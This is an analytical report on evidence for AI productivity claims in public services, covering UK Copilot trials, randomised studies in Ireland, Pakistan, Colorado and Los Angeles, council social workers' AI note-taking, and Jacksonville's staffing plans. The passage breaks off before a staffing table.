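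If half a million civil servants, roughly the whole British civil service, each saved 26 minutes a day, and the government could turn every minute into posts it no longer had to fill, it would need about 28,000 fewer posts. At £60,000 a year each, that would save £1.7 billion, less than 4% of the target, before paying for the software. The target also covers hospitals, schools and councils, where most public employees work, so this calculation does not test the whole plan. But AI office assistants in the civil service can supply only a small part of the planned savings.

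Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs in October 2025 that the projected saving of £45 billion would be very difficult to reach without "pretty meaningful headcount reductions" or cuts in capital spending, according to Fudzilla, a technology news site. The Treasury seems to have been cautious too, leaving the figure out of its June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets. When an MP asked why, the minister responsible described the figure as a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Jones (2025) in *Public Sector*.

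### Parliament's questions

In March 2026 Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, wrote to the Cabinet Office about these claims. In his letter, *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026), he asked how the government had calculated the "curiously specific" 26 minutes and whether it had excluded any tasks or groups of staff. He assumed that the data were self-reported and might not represent the time actually saved.

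The published report had already answered part of this by describing the bands and their midpoints. Clifton-Brown also asked how the government would turn saved time into benefits for the public sector, and whether those benefits would exceed the costs of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security. The trial had not addressed either question. A majority of users (85%) had told the Government Digital Service that Copilot was good value, but they were not paying for it themselves. The Department for Business and Trade was still assessing value for money when it published its evaluation.

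Others have made similar complaints. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that a single productivity estimate could contribute to decisions to spend billions and change workforce planning for thousands of civil servants, according to Markson's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (2026). A month later the Commons science and technology committee found that the government had no detailed, measurable plan for its digital reforms, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026).

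### From trial to roll-out

Nine of the 12 organisations kept Copilot licences after the trial, without waiting for better evidence. Microsoft, which sells the licences, says the government came to hold 31,000 of them. In June 2026 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said that an AI roll-out at the Ministry of Justice would save "thousands of days" of staff time and help to cut court delays, according to Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026).

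The largest roll-out is in the health service. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) says it followed a trial with 30,000 people that reported a saving of 43 minutes a day. The roll-out covers about 25 times as many users as the 2024 civil service trial. If the estimated saving is wrong by one minute a day per user, the total error equals the working time of about 1,100 full-time staff.

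Buying licences may also be easier than reorganising work around AI. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, compares AI with the electric motor, which did little for factories while it only turned the old central drive shaft. Factories gained much more once managers had rearranged the floor and given each machine its own motor. The British trial put Copilot into existing jobs for three months. Departments were still handing out licences in October, and many staff were away in late December. The trial could not have tested what would happen if a department reorganised its work around the tool.

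## Two studies that compared AI users with non-users

The Government Digital Service surveyed only officials who had Copilot, so it could not tell how they would have done without it. A British ministry and Ireland's central bank compared staff who had an AI tool with staff who did not. Such a comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. The ministry gave licences to volunteers, then used statistics to try to correct for differences between the groups. The central bank assigned its tool at random, which is more reliable, but it tested people on a set task that took an hour or less.

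### Copilot at the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, gave out 3,549 Copilot licences for a trial from October 2024 to March 2025 and published its evaluation in January 2026. The licences went to central office staff in areas such as policy, finance and digital services, so the results don't cover jobcentre staff, who deal with claimants in person. Staff volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, and the department allocated licences first come, first served.

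In February 2025 the evaluators sent a survey to every licence holder, and 1,716 replied (48%). In March they wrote to 9,300 staff without licences, a random sample with a similar mix of grades and business areas, and 2,535 replied (27%). They had not surveyed anyone before the trial, so they had no baseline to show whether the two groups already differed. All their measures were self-reported.

The evaluators also wrote down in advance the eleven comparisons they would make and set a stricter test for each, because making many comparisons increases the chance of finding a difference by luck.

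### What the regression does

The simplest analysis would subtract one group's average from the other's. But suppose senior staff spend 30 minutes a day longer on email than junior staff, and also hold more of the licences. Copilot would then look like a waste of time. A regression deals with this by estimating several effects at once:

outcome = starting level + effect of a licence + effects of grade, age, job and so on + an unexplained remainder

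In the example, the analyst would use the regression to estimate the 30 minutes by comparing senior and junior staff within each group, then subtract it and credit Copilot only with the rest of the difference. In effect, the method compares users with non-users of the same grade, age and job.

The department's evaluators adjusted for business area, grade, gender, age, type of job, health conditions, interest in AI and experience with AI tools. They used seemingly unrelated regression to estimate the effects on time, job satisfaction and quality jointly, because someone who is unusually happy at work may also rate their own work unusually highly. Joint estimation can make the estimates more precise. But the evaluators couldn't adjust for things the survey didn't ask about, such as how motivated people were or how good their managers were.

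### Nineteen minutes per task

The evaluators' main result was an average saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, with the most time saved on searching and email:

| Task | Estimated saving (minutes a day) |
|---|---|
| Searching for existing information | 26 |
| Writing emails | 25 |
| Summarising information | 24 |
| Producing or editing written material | 20 |
| Scheduling meetings | 19 |
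| Checking one's own writing | 17 |
| Data analysis or coding | 15 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 9 |

The 19 minutes is the mean of these eight figures, which add up to 155 minutes. The department's own summary and Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) both present the 19 minutes as the total that staff saved each day. But if each figure in the table is a daily saving, someone who did all eight tasks would save more than two and a half hours, over a third of the working day.

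That is hard to believe, and most users did not claim anything like it. When asked directly how much time Copilot saved them, 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than half an hour. Counting these bands as the cross-government trial did gives an average of about 37 minutes. The department therefore has at least three possible answers, 19, 37 and 155 minutes, and the 19 is not comparable with the larger trial's 26 minutes because the two figures measure different things.

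Part of the problem is how the evaluators measured time. They describe the measure as time saved in one place and time spent on each task in another, but only time spent makes sense for people who didn't have Copilot. They also recorded each answer as the lowest value in its band, so "15 to 30 minutes" became 15. Someone who cut a task from 31 minutes to 29 would therefore appear to have saved 15 minutes.

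The savings on individual tasks are also odd. Meeting notes were among the most common uses of Copilot but show the smallest saving, perhaps because staff without Copilot write up few meetings and so have little time to save. Scheduling shows a saving of 19 minutes, although staff who kept diaries at the Department for Business and Trade saved no time on it. Some of the 19 minutes probably reflects differences in who was in the two groups or how they answered.

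### How volunteers can produce a gain

The two groups were fairly similar in grade, age and job, but differed in their initial interest in Copilot and their experience with AI. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a very strong association), having a licence scored 0.48 with initial interest and 0.34 with AI experience. No other characteristic scored above 0.16.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that Copilot has no effect on job satisfaction, but people who like new technology are happier at work and score 5.6 out of 7 on average, while everyone else scores 4.8. If 80% of licence holders like technology and only 30% of the others do, licence holders will average 5.44 and the others 5.04. The evaluators would see a 0.4-point gain that Copilot did not cause.

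The department's estimates changed as follows when the evaluators adjusted for more characteristics:

| Adjusted for | Time saved (mean per task) | Job satisfaction (7-point scale) | Quality of own work (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 minutes | +0.70 | +0.48 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 minutes | +0.67 | +0.47 |
| The same, plus interest in AI and experience with it | 19 minutes | +0.56 | +0.49 |

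A gain of 0.56 points is equivalent to just over half of the users each giving an answer one step higher. Adjusting for enthusiasm lowered the estimate from 0.67 to 0.56, so the bias had made Copilot look better for job satisfaction than it was. The adjusted estimate is probably still too high, because survey questions about interest and experience measure enthusiasm only roughly. Several users also said that their managers had encouraged them to apply, and people with such managers may be more satisfied with their jobs regardless of Copilot.

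People's satisfaction with the quality of their own work barely changed, and no one assessed the work itself. Users had a reason to rate their work generously, since 77% were extremely interested in keeping their licences.

The direction of the bias is much less clear for time. Adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimate from 11 minutes to 19. The evaluators think that people who are keen on AI spend longer on these tasks anyway, for instance polishing their emails, so a plain comparison hides part of the time Copilot saves them. They may be right, but they asked users about their initial interest after the users had worked with Copilot for months, and a good experience may have affected what they remembered. Few non-users were as keen as the typical user, so the adjusted figure also depends heavily on a small number of people. The evaluators had committed in advance to the version with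 all the adjustments, so they did not pick 19 because it was the largest number. Still, an estimate that nearly doubles after adjusting for one characteristic is fragile, and the true effect could be smaller or larger.

### What users did with the time

Of the 1,541 users who answered a question about the time they saved, 89% said they spent it on other work. About 60% used some of it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. In 19 longer interviews, staff described moving from routine administration to projects and strategy, and some took on extra responsibilities. A few took breaks they used to skip. One checked Copilot's output so thoroughly that doing the job by hand would have been better.

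Most of the saved time therefore went back into work. Nearly two-thirds of users (65%) said Copilot made them feel more fulfilled, and some called it a "comfort blanket". The evaluators did not measure the department's output, so they can't tell whether either claimants or ministers benefited.

### A random draw at Ireland's central bank

An employer with more applicants than licences can avoid most of these problems by assigning the licences at random. Technology enthusiasts, fast readers and people with good managers then tend to end up in both groups in similar proportions, even if nobody measured those things. The groups can still differ by chance, especially if they are small, and tests of statistical significance allow for that.

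Microsoft ran a lottery for Copilot licences at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024, according to *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). Some people who win a licence never use it, so researchers usually report both the average effect of receiving a licence and the effect of using one. If winners save an average of 6 minutes a day and 60% of them use the tool, those who use it save 10 minutes a day. A finance ministry would care more about the 6 minutes, because it pays for every licence.

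*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of the total. The researchers, who also worked at the bank, preregistered the trial by publishing their plan beforehand, so they could not choose the most flattering measure afterwards. Participants picked either a document task or a data task, and everyone first did a short test without AI. The researchers then gave a random part of each group an AI tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and gave everyone up to 60 minutes for the main task. The markers did not know who had used AI.

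| | Documents, with AI | Documents, without | Data, with AI | Data, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.21 out of 4 | 1.89 out of 4 | 32.3 out of 40 | 36.5 out of 40 |
| Average time | 33 minutes | 50 minutes | 33.5 minutes | 32.5 minutes |

### Better answers about documents

In the document task, 76 people answered twelve questions about an Irish insurer's report on its finances and management. Some had an AI chatbot that searched the report for relevant passages and drafted answers from them. They scored 17% higher and took 34% less time than those without AI. The gain in quality ranged from 12% to 18%, depending on how the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds and first test scores.

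More than a third of that gain came from one question, about whether the report clearly identified the roles of the board and its committees. People with AI averaged 2.56 points on it, compared with 1.14 for those without. A quarter of those without AI answered with little more than "yes" or "no", which earned at most one point. Chatbots rarely answer so briefly, so Fitzpatrick and colleagues may have measured the length of answers as well as understanding. They recommend clearer questions in future trials.

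AI users did worse when the answer was scattered across the report. When asked to describe the insurer's business model, they averaged 1.1 points, compared with 1.93 for people who read the report themselves. The chatbot passed only selected passages to the model, which suits questions whose answer is in one place. Newer models can often process a whole report at once, so this weakness may have shrunk.

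The half who scored lower on the first test gained the most. With AI, their average rose from 1.38 to 2.12, though some of that rise is probably regression to the mean, as in the North Carolina pilot. Comparing people with and without AI on the same task is fairer. In the stronger half, AI users scored 2.28 and the others 2.05, a difference of 0.23. Since the overall difference was 0.32, the difference in the weaker half must have been roughly 0.4. AI therefore helped both halves and slightly narrowed the gap between them. Both halves also worked faster with AI.

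### Worse answers about data

The 67 people in the data task had to find 40 figures in an insurer's regulatory returns. Those without AI used a spreadsheet with ready-made summary tables. Those with AI typed questions into an application that turned them into database queries. The AI users got 12% fewer figures right and were no faster.

Many participants had chosen this task because they worked with data, and 49 of the 67 had a perfect score on the first test, so AI had little room to help. It could still hurt their performance, mostly because of how they phrased their questions. Some left out the word "ratio" when they asked about a capital ratio and received the wrong figure. Others asked about twelve lines of business one at a time when a single question would have been enough. People with more experience of generative AI scored higher with the tool, which suggests that practice or training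 would have helped. The result is a poor guide to how the same tool would work for staff who can't use a spreadsheet well.

### What a set task leaves out

Random assignment makes it possible to tell whether AI caused the difference between these groups, but the volunteers may not be typical of the other 93% of the bank's staff. About a quarter of participants also dropped out, and if those who struggled with the chatbot were more likely to leave, the results would overstate its benefits. Participants did the task in their own time and reported how long it took themselves.

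The bank also chose the tasks and told people to use the tool. In an ordinary week, staff decide when to open a chatbot, and they might soon learn not to use it on data. The value of the 17 minutes saved on the document task depends on how often someone has to read an unfamiliar report. A supervisor who does so once a month would save less than three and a half hours a year. A one-hour exercise also can't show whether the employer would use the saved time for more inspections, or whether a mistake would reach an insurer.

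These limits remain with a newer model. *AI and the future of work*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar trial with a model from early 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 500 people recruited online, who were not officials, to do general office tasks with or without AI. AI users scored 25% higher, but the difference in average time between the two groups was not statistically significant.

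### More cases from judges in Pakistan

In the most useful newer trial, held in working courts, researchers counted cases rather than minutes. The economist Sultan Mehmood and colleagues tested an assistant called JudgeGPT with 1,559 trial judges, about half of Pakistan's total, according to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). JudgeGPT combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 130,000 court opinions and statutes. The researchers assigned access at random. In the first wave, which began in February 2024, 487 judges got the tool and a training course, while 492 were due to wait until September.

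Access to JudgeGPT raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%. The researchers found no matching fall in the quality of decisions, and the number of appeals dropped slightly. Appeals are an imperfect check on quality, because a wronged party may lack the money to appeal. But the number of cases resolved is much closer to a measure of productivity than anything in the British trials. Courts with a long backlog are also a good place to look for such a gain.

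Most of the 6.3% gain disappeared without training, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. The training steered judges towards using JudgeGPT to improve their text and away from broad legal questions, where a wrong answer takes longer to spot. Judges asked it to assess a decision or draft the reasoning itself in only about a fifth of their requests.

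### Unemployment claims in Colorado

A much smaller American trial had a less encouraging result. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department on a tool for adjudicators, the officials who decide whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefits. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them further questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions.

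Eight adjudicators worked on past claims for one week with the tool and one week without it, in random order. Each person served as their own comparison, which matters in such a small group because adjudicators differ a lot. The software timed each of the 788 drafts, and reviewers judged pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half believed it saved time. But the measured saving was 4 seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. The tool sped up some easy claims, but on harder ones adjudicators spent the time they had saved editing the draft. With only eight people, Magesh and colleagues could have missed a modest effect, and there are signs that the tool helped some of them. Two adjudicators said it often found topics they would have missed, and reviewers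 strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it.

The trial also shows that comparing AI drafts with past work can mislead. Reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questions officials had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The participants may have been better than average or taken more care because researchers were watching, and they weren't rushing to clear a queue of claims. An agency with no comparison group would have seen only the first result, and might have bought the tool because of it.

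American police officers have misjudged how much time a similar tool saves them. *No Man's Hand* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, in which AI did not significantly change the time it took to write a report. In *Writing at the speed of hype* (2025), Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed officers after a randomised trial of AI report writing, and 48% of those who had used the tool said it saved them time.

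The Colorado tool used a small version of Llama 3, an open model from 2024, and JudgeGPT used GPT-4, which is older. Neither tool was an AI agent that could carry a case through several steps by itself. Current models would probably draft better questions, but Colorado required all claims data to stay inside its own systems, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. Other agencies with sensitive records may face the same restriction, so their staff may not get the tools that score best in public tests.

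### When the AI is wrong

An average gain can hide the harm from individual wrong answers. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured that harm among 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles. The caseworkers were employed by charities, not the government, but they help people apply for food benefits and face many of the same rules as officials. Each answered 45 difficult questions. A random group of 94 saw a suggestion with every question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were right.

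Caseworkers got 49% of the answers right without chatbot suggestions, 57% with suggestions that were 53% to 73% accurate, and 76% with suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate. Even the less accurate suggestions helped on average, but on easy questions, which most people could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also ignored many correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, those whose suggestions were all correct got only 65% right.

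An employer that relies on staff to catch a chatbot's mistakes should expect both problems. Staff may also lose interest in the chatbot. In a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, use tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

Caseworkers still need to check newer models' answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked highest on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of 459 questions about food benefits, with 77% of its answers correct.

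## AI note-taking by council social workers

Council social workers in Britain use AI tools during visits to people's homes, where they assess what care an older person needs or whether a child is safe. The tools record the conversation and draft the notes. By early 2025, 85 councils were using Magic Notes, a tool made by the company Beam.

The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) surveyed 350 social workers, who worked an average of 45 hours a week. They spent 29 of those hours at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families, according to Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025). But social workers had reasons to distrust a technical fix. Those interviewed by Wassall, Ashurst and Hron (2024) described overwhelmingly negative experiences with earlier systems.

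### From a visit to a signed record

A social worker visiting an elderly man to find out whether he needs help at home explains the tool and, if he agrees, records their conversation on her phone. The software transcribes the recording, and a language model drafts a case note or an assessment from the transcript. Newcastle City Council explains in its public record of how it uses Magic Notes that staff then edit the draft and copy it into the council's case system. Neath Port Talbot, in Wales, requires social workers to approve the text before they enter it, according to Knowledge Hub's *Supporting Adult Social Services*.

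What goes into the draft depends on the template used. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, said at a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that the template for general meetings keeps small talk about the weather and football, while the one for formal supervision leaves it out. His council gave Beam 10 to 20 anonymised examples of good case notes as the basis for the council's own template.

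Copying the text by hand is a small nuisance, but it gives the social worker a last chance to read it. Some councils are considering automating this step. Morgan said he would refuse to use a tool that wrote directly into the record, because a member of staff has to take responsibility for each entry.

### What the councils measured

Councils have mostly run short pilots with about 20 staff. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* and St Helens Borough Council (2025) give time savings reported by the staff themselves. Swindon also measured how long the work took before its trial, according to Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*.

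| Council | Who or what the pilot covered | How the council measured time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swindon | 184 meetings in adult social care, 2024 | Baseline timings and staff surveys | 63% less time on assessments and case notes |
| Somerset | 20 staff in children's services | Staff reports | About 11 hours a week saved per practitioner |
| St Helens | 17 practitioners in adult and children's services, winter 2024–25 | Staff reports | About 3.7 hours a week saved |
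| Dumfries and Galloway | One adult protection team | Staff reports and council data | Up to nine hours a week saved |

Somerset's figure is three times that of St Helens for the same product. The staff may have had different amounts to write up, or the councils may have asked different questions. Somerset also reported a 46% cut in weekly admin time, which implies that its staff used to spend roughly 24 hours a week on admin. That is believable given BASW's figure of 29 hours, so social workers could save much more than the 26 minutes a day that civil servants reported. But the groups were small, and people who join a pilot tend to be keen.

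Beam commissioned the best-known evaluation of its tool, Magic Notes. Two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute analysed use of the tool and feedback from 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden, and interviewed 11 of them, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. Staff rated Magic Notes 4.26 out of 5 on average, though a user rating can't show whether the records got better. Even though Beam paid for the evaluation, the researchers also reported complaints about misspelt names, unfounded assumptions and slow editing.

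Few councils have published what they paid. Solihull's pilot, described in CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*, cost £25,000 for 20 volunteers over 12 weeks, or about £104 per person per week. If an hour of a social worker's time costs £30, each volunteer would have to save about three and a half hours a week to cover the cost. The saving reported in St Helens would barely cover it, and Somerset's would cover it three times over. A full roll-out probably costs less per person.

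In Swindon, follow-up notes took an hour and a half instead of four hours, and the assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 35. The shorter conversation may not be a benefit. Some of the time saved may be time the social worker used to spend writing while the other person waited. Morgan said that some staff in his council had lost 30% to 40% of complex meetings this way. But even if Swindon staff had lost 40%, removing the pauses would leave 54 minutes of conversation. The other 19 minutes were probably conversation too, in which someone might have mentioned a problem relevant to their care, such as a fall in the bath.

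### An evening without the laptop

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Scribe and Prejudice*, an independent study of AI note-taking tools in social work, in February 2026. The study is based on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used AI transcription, but also with council managers and technical experts. The interviews covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and took place between spring and autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026). This is enough to show what happens in some teams, but not how common it is.

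Most of the social workers liked the tools. Some said they had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. For many, the biggest change was working less in the evenings. One who used to work into the early hours told the researchers "I'm not turning my laptop on at the weekend", as Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports. Others worked roughly nine to five for the first time in years. Office workers in the Copilot trials also reported greater satisfaction, but few of them had been working so many unpaid hours before.

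Social workers also said they could pay more attention to people when they weren't taking notes. One used the time she saved to message children to ask how school had gone, in addition to the contact the law required. In Beam's study, a social worker with dyslexia, arthritis and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said the tool at least halved the time an assessment took.

Recording does not suit everyone. Some children had bad memories of recorded police interviews, and social workers avoided using the tools with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia. The software also works poorly in noisy hospitals and when members of a large family talk at once.

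### Invented and softened statements

One social worker found suicidal thoughts in an AI-generated record that the client had never mentioned. She removed the passage before it reached the council's system. If she had missed it, colleagues might have planned the person's care around a crisis that didn't exist. Other interviewees reported "gibberish", wrong names and a child's file that included remarks about someone's cat. One said the way her tool referred to children was horrific, and she spent a lot of time correcting it.

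A social worker who was at the meeting can recognise an invented crisis more easily than softened language. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, from the London School of Economics, reports on a test of how language models summarise case notes. The models used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women, and were more likely to leave out similar needs in women or describe them in milder terms. Each summary may look reasonable by itself, so a social worker checking a single draft can't see a bias that appears only when someone compares many of them. Softer wording matters because councils use these records to decide how much care someone gets. The researchers could not say which models councils were using, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

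AI notes should be compared with the notes social workers would otherwise write, often late and from memory. Morgan recalled that his own notes grew shorter and less revealing as his workload rose. Parker (2026), a director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, accepts in *Scribe and prejudice?* that AI records might be as good as a stretched social worker's, or better. Councils could find out by having reviewers compare both kinds of record with a recording of the same meeting. Most evaluations the institute came across focused on time.

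### Two minutes of checking, or hours

Councils and vendors rely on the social worker to catch errors, an arrangement the industry calls a "human in the loop", but they have not agreed on what the social worker should do. Some interviewees read through a draft in two minutes. Others compared it line by line with what they remembered, and a few of them said they saved no time.

Reported time savings are hard to interpret because the social workers who save the most time may be those who check the AI's notes least. A manager who praises big savings may encourage staff to read the notes carelessly. One social worker said her team usually discussed how much time the tool had saved rather than the quality of the notes.

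No interviewee believed their own records contained AI errors, but some had seen them in colleagues' records. Those colleagues may well have thought they checked carefully too. Better software may not solve this, because people tend to check less carefully when a tool is usually right. In the Los Angeles experiment with benefits questions, wrong suggestions misled caseworkers even on questions most could answer alone. Dumfries and Galloway also has line managers check records, which takes up some of the time saved.

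American officials have faced the same trade-off. Colorado's adjudicators saved time on easy claims but lost it editing drafts on harder ones. They could compare each draft with the claim, but checking is harder when the fault lies in how developers built the tool. The New York union DC 37 told city officials about an audit of an AI tool at the city's child welfare agency. Even a caseworker who knows the family well can't correct for the tool's flaws. Developers had trained it on ten-year-old data, and it used factors that stand in for race, according to DC 37's *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026).

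Whether social workers check AI notes also matters to carers. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) showed English carers one of three versions of a care assessment, chosen at random. In these, the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Carers rated the version that didn't mention a check much worse on almost every measure. They rated checked AI notes as more transparent than handwritten notes, but worse for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case.

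### Thinking while writing

A social worker who writes an assessment herself has to decide what mattered in the visit and what to recommend. While writing, she may notice that two things the family told her contradict each other. If she starts from a fluent AI draft, she may miss the contradiction. In BASW's survey, 32% of social workers spent no time on reflective practice in a typical week and another 42% spent less than an hour, so for many of them, writing up may be the main chance to think a case through.

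Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study worried about losing their professional judgement and their own voice. One interviewee in Beam's study felt the summaries were "almost making professional judgements". In a survey of 155 social workers for Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, 83% thought AI could reduce paperwork, but only 46% thought it could help identify risk and need.

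Social workers can do the reasoning for an assessment aloud and leave only the typing to the tool. The social worker with dyslexia talked to Magic Notes for 20 minutes, explaining what the person had said and what to make of it, and then corrected the draft. Others dictated their thoughts in the car after a visit. The risk of losing skill is greater for someone who records the visit and accepts whatever summary comes back, and greatest for a new social worker who has never learned to write an assessment without help. There is little evence so far on whether skill is being lost. A council could test this by asking staff who trained with and without the tool to assess the same case unaided.

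### Who answers for a mistake

The social worker signs the record, and BASW's first guidance on AI, issued in 2025, warned that the person using the tool is ultimately accountable. Their liability increases if they use AI on a personal device without their employer's permission, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*.

Holding social workers responsible for errors in AI-written notes is reasonable for a wrong name, which anyone can correct, but not for a hidden bias. The council chose the product, Beam designed it, and another company may have trained the underlying model. Social workers can't inspect any of those decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that staff could face professional or legal consequences for the software's errors, and that it is unclear who would be responsible if a court relied on such an error.

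Dumfries and Galloway has Beam delete transcripts within 90 days, which protects privacy. But if a parent challenges a note a year later, nobody can compare it with what was said. Most handwritten notes can't be checked this way either, but the people who wrote them chose the words.

Rules on these tools differ between agencies. Some councils ban them in formal legal processes while others allow them, and some police forces do not allow them in joint meetings about a child. The profession's regulator has hesitated to settle the matter. At a 2026 event described in Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice*, participants disagreed about whether detailed guidance would help or would undermine the principle that social workers are accountable for what they do.

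### More visits or shorter days

Social workers have so far kept most of the time saved, and they decide how to use it. A team leader told the Ada Lovelace Institute that this could change if employers raised caseloads or set targets. In the survey of ten countries, expectations had risen most where employers had adopted AI.

AI note-taking has already changed social workers' jobs in some councils. One council bought a tool to reduce its backlog. Its social workers got through many more cases, but they still worked long hours and felt that their conversations with people were no better. Another council bought one to improve work–life balance, and its staff went home at five and saw more of their children, but they did not describe deeper improvements in their work with clients. Managers' decisions about how to use the time saved, not the software itself, determined both results.

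One manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. Swindon's timings give an idea of what that would involve, if each visit were a full assessment:

| | Conversation | Notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit without AI | 1 h 30 min | 4 h | 5 h 30 min |
| Two visits with AI, conversations as long as before | 3 h | 3 h | 6 h |
| Two visits with AI, conversations of 35 minutes | 1 h 10 min | 3 h | 4 h 10 min |

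If conversations stay as long as before, the second visit uses up all the time saved and adds half an hour to the day, not counting extra travel. Social workers can meet the target comfortably only if they also spend much less time talking to each person. They would then help two people a day instead of one, which matters a great deal to someone on a waiting list. But their job would be harder than before because they would have twice as many families to think about.

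Unpaid overtime also makes it harder to work out how much capacity AI note-taking adds. When Dumfries and Galloway studied how its children's social workers spent their time, it found that they worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week. Its adult protection team later reported saving up to nine hours a week with Magic Notes. If children's social workers saved as much, they could stop working unpaid overtime, but the council could use the saved hours for new cases only if the overtime continued.

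### What the profession asks for, and what councils reply

BASW asked in February 2025 whether the tools would free up time for relationships with people or lead to higher caseloads. The Social Workers Union raised similar concerns. John McGowan, its general secretary at the time, called for rules and oversight and said that AI should not be a "quick fix" that delays other support. BASW's guidance asks employers to train staff, evaluate their tools continuously and appoint a senior practitioner to oversee ethical use. In a national survey of 1,179 American social workers, two-thirds said the profession most needed ethical guidelines, client protections and training, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Moritz Center for Societal Impact releases full findings from national AI survey*.

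Parker adds that employers should set aside part of the saved time for checking before they count any of it as an efficiency gain. A council could do this fairly easily by timing a sample of careful checks, subtracting the result from its estimated saving, and basing caseloads on the remainder.

Councils have taken different approaches to caseloads. Morgan said from the start that his council was not trying to cut costs, and he refused to add cases because his staff were already too busy. He made training compulsory for 1,100 people but made using the tool optional, and about 300 use it regularly. Kingston, in London, calculated the financial benefit and put an efficiency saving towards services that prevent people from needing care, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. Melanie Williams, then president of the association of adult social care directors, expected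 both more time with people and "real cost benefits" for councils, though each hour saved can go towards only one of them.

Morgan's promise is a management decision, and a successor with a smaller budget could reverse it. A union that wanted more security could ask for a written agreement on caseloads before the council renews its licences. Dumfries and Galloway planned to repeat its study of how staff spend their week once the tool had been in full use for a year. If staff are spending fewer hours at the computer, that study should show whether they use the time to see families, take on new cases or finish work earlier.

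## Jacksonville's plan for fewer staff, and what job counts show

Stephen Morgan said that his council in Scotland was not using AI to cut costs. In Jacksonville, Florida, by contrast, a spokesperson said in June 2026 that the mayor's office and department directors had told employees to use AI to serve the community with potentially fewer staff (Lister, 2026, *City of Jacksonville incorporates AI into accounting, permitting and other services*). The spokesperson set no target for the number of posts. Six months later, a tax vote, rather than software, has given the city a strong reason to employ fewer people.

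### Invoices, permits and claims

Jacksonville is giving Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant from the British trials, to staff across all departments for emails, summaries and reports. It has also finished a pilot of AI for managing contracts, from drafting to renewal. Other tools do narrower jobs:

| Department | What staff use AI for |
|---|---|
| Accounting | Taking in invoices from vendors |
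| Public Works | The first review of permit applications (a pilot of SwiftGov, a program for city governments) |
| Risk Management | Writing to claimants in other languages, summarising claims and medical histories, drafting replies, detecting fraud |
| Economic Development and the Downtown Investment Authority | Finding deadlines and obligations in long contracts |
| Employee Services | Researching policy, analysing eligibility, summarising laws |
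| Animal Care | Matching people with pets to adopt |

Of these uses, invoice processing is the most likely to eliminate a job. If a clerk spends most of the day copying figures from invoices into the accounting system, software that does the copying removes most of the clerk's work. Copilot saves thousands of people a few minutes at a time, which is much harder to turn into job cuts. Fraud detection raises a different problem, because rejecting a claim just because the software flagged it comes close to automated decision-making.

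The city has also set up a committee to write an AI policy for its employees, so the instruction to use AI apparently came before the rules for using it.

### Six posts fewer, 74 more

Jacksonville's council caps the number of employees each department may have. For 2025–26, the budget year that ended in September 2026, the caps added up to 8,199 posts, according to the Jacksonville Council Auditor’s Office's *Budget Summary Fiscal Year 2025/26* (2025). These are the figures for the fire service, which has grown most, and for some of the offices where AI might matter:

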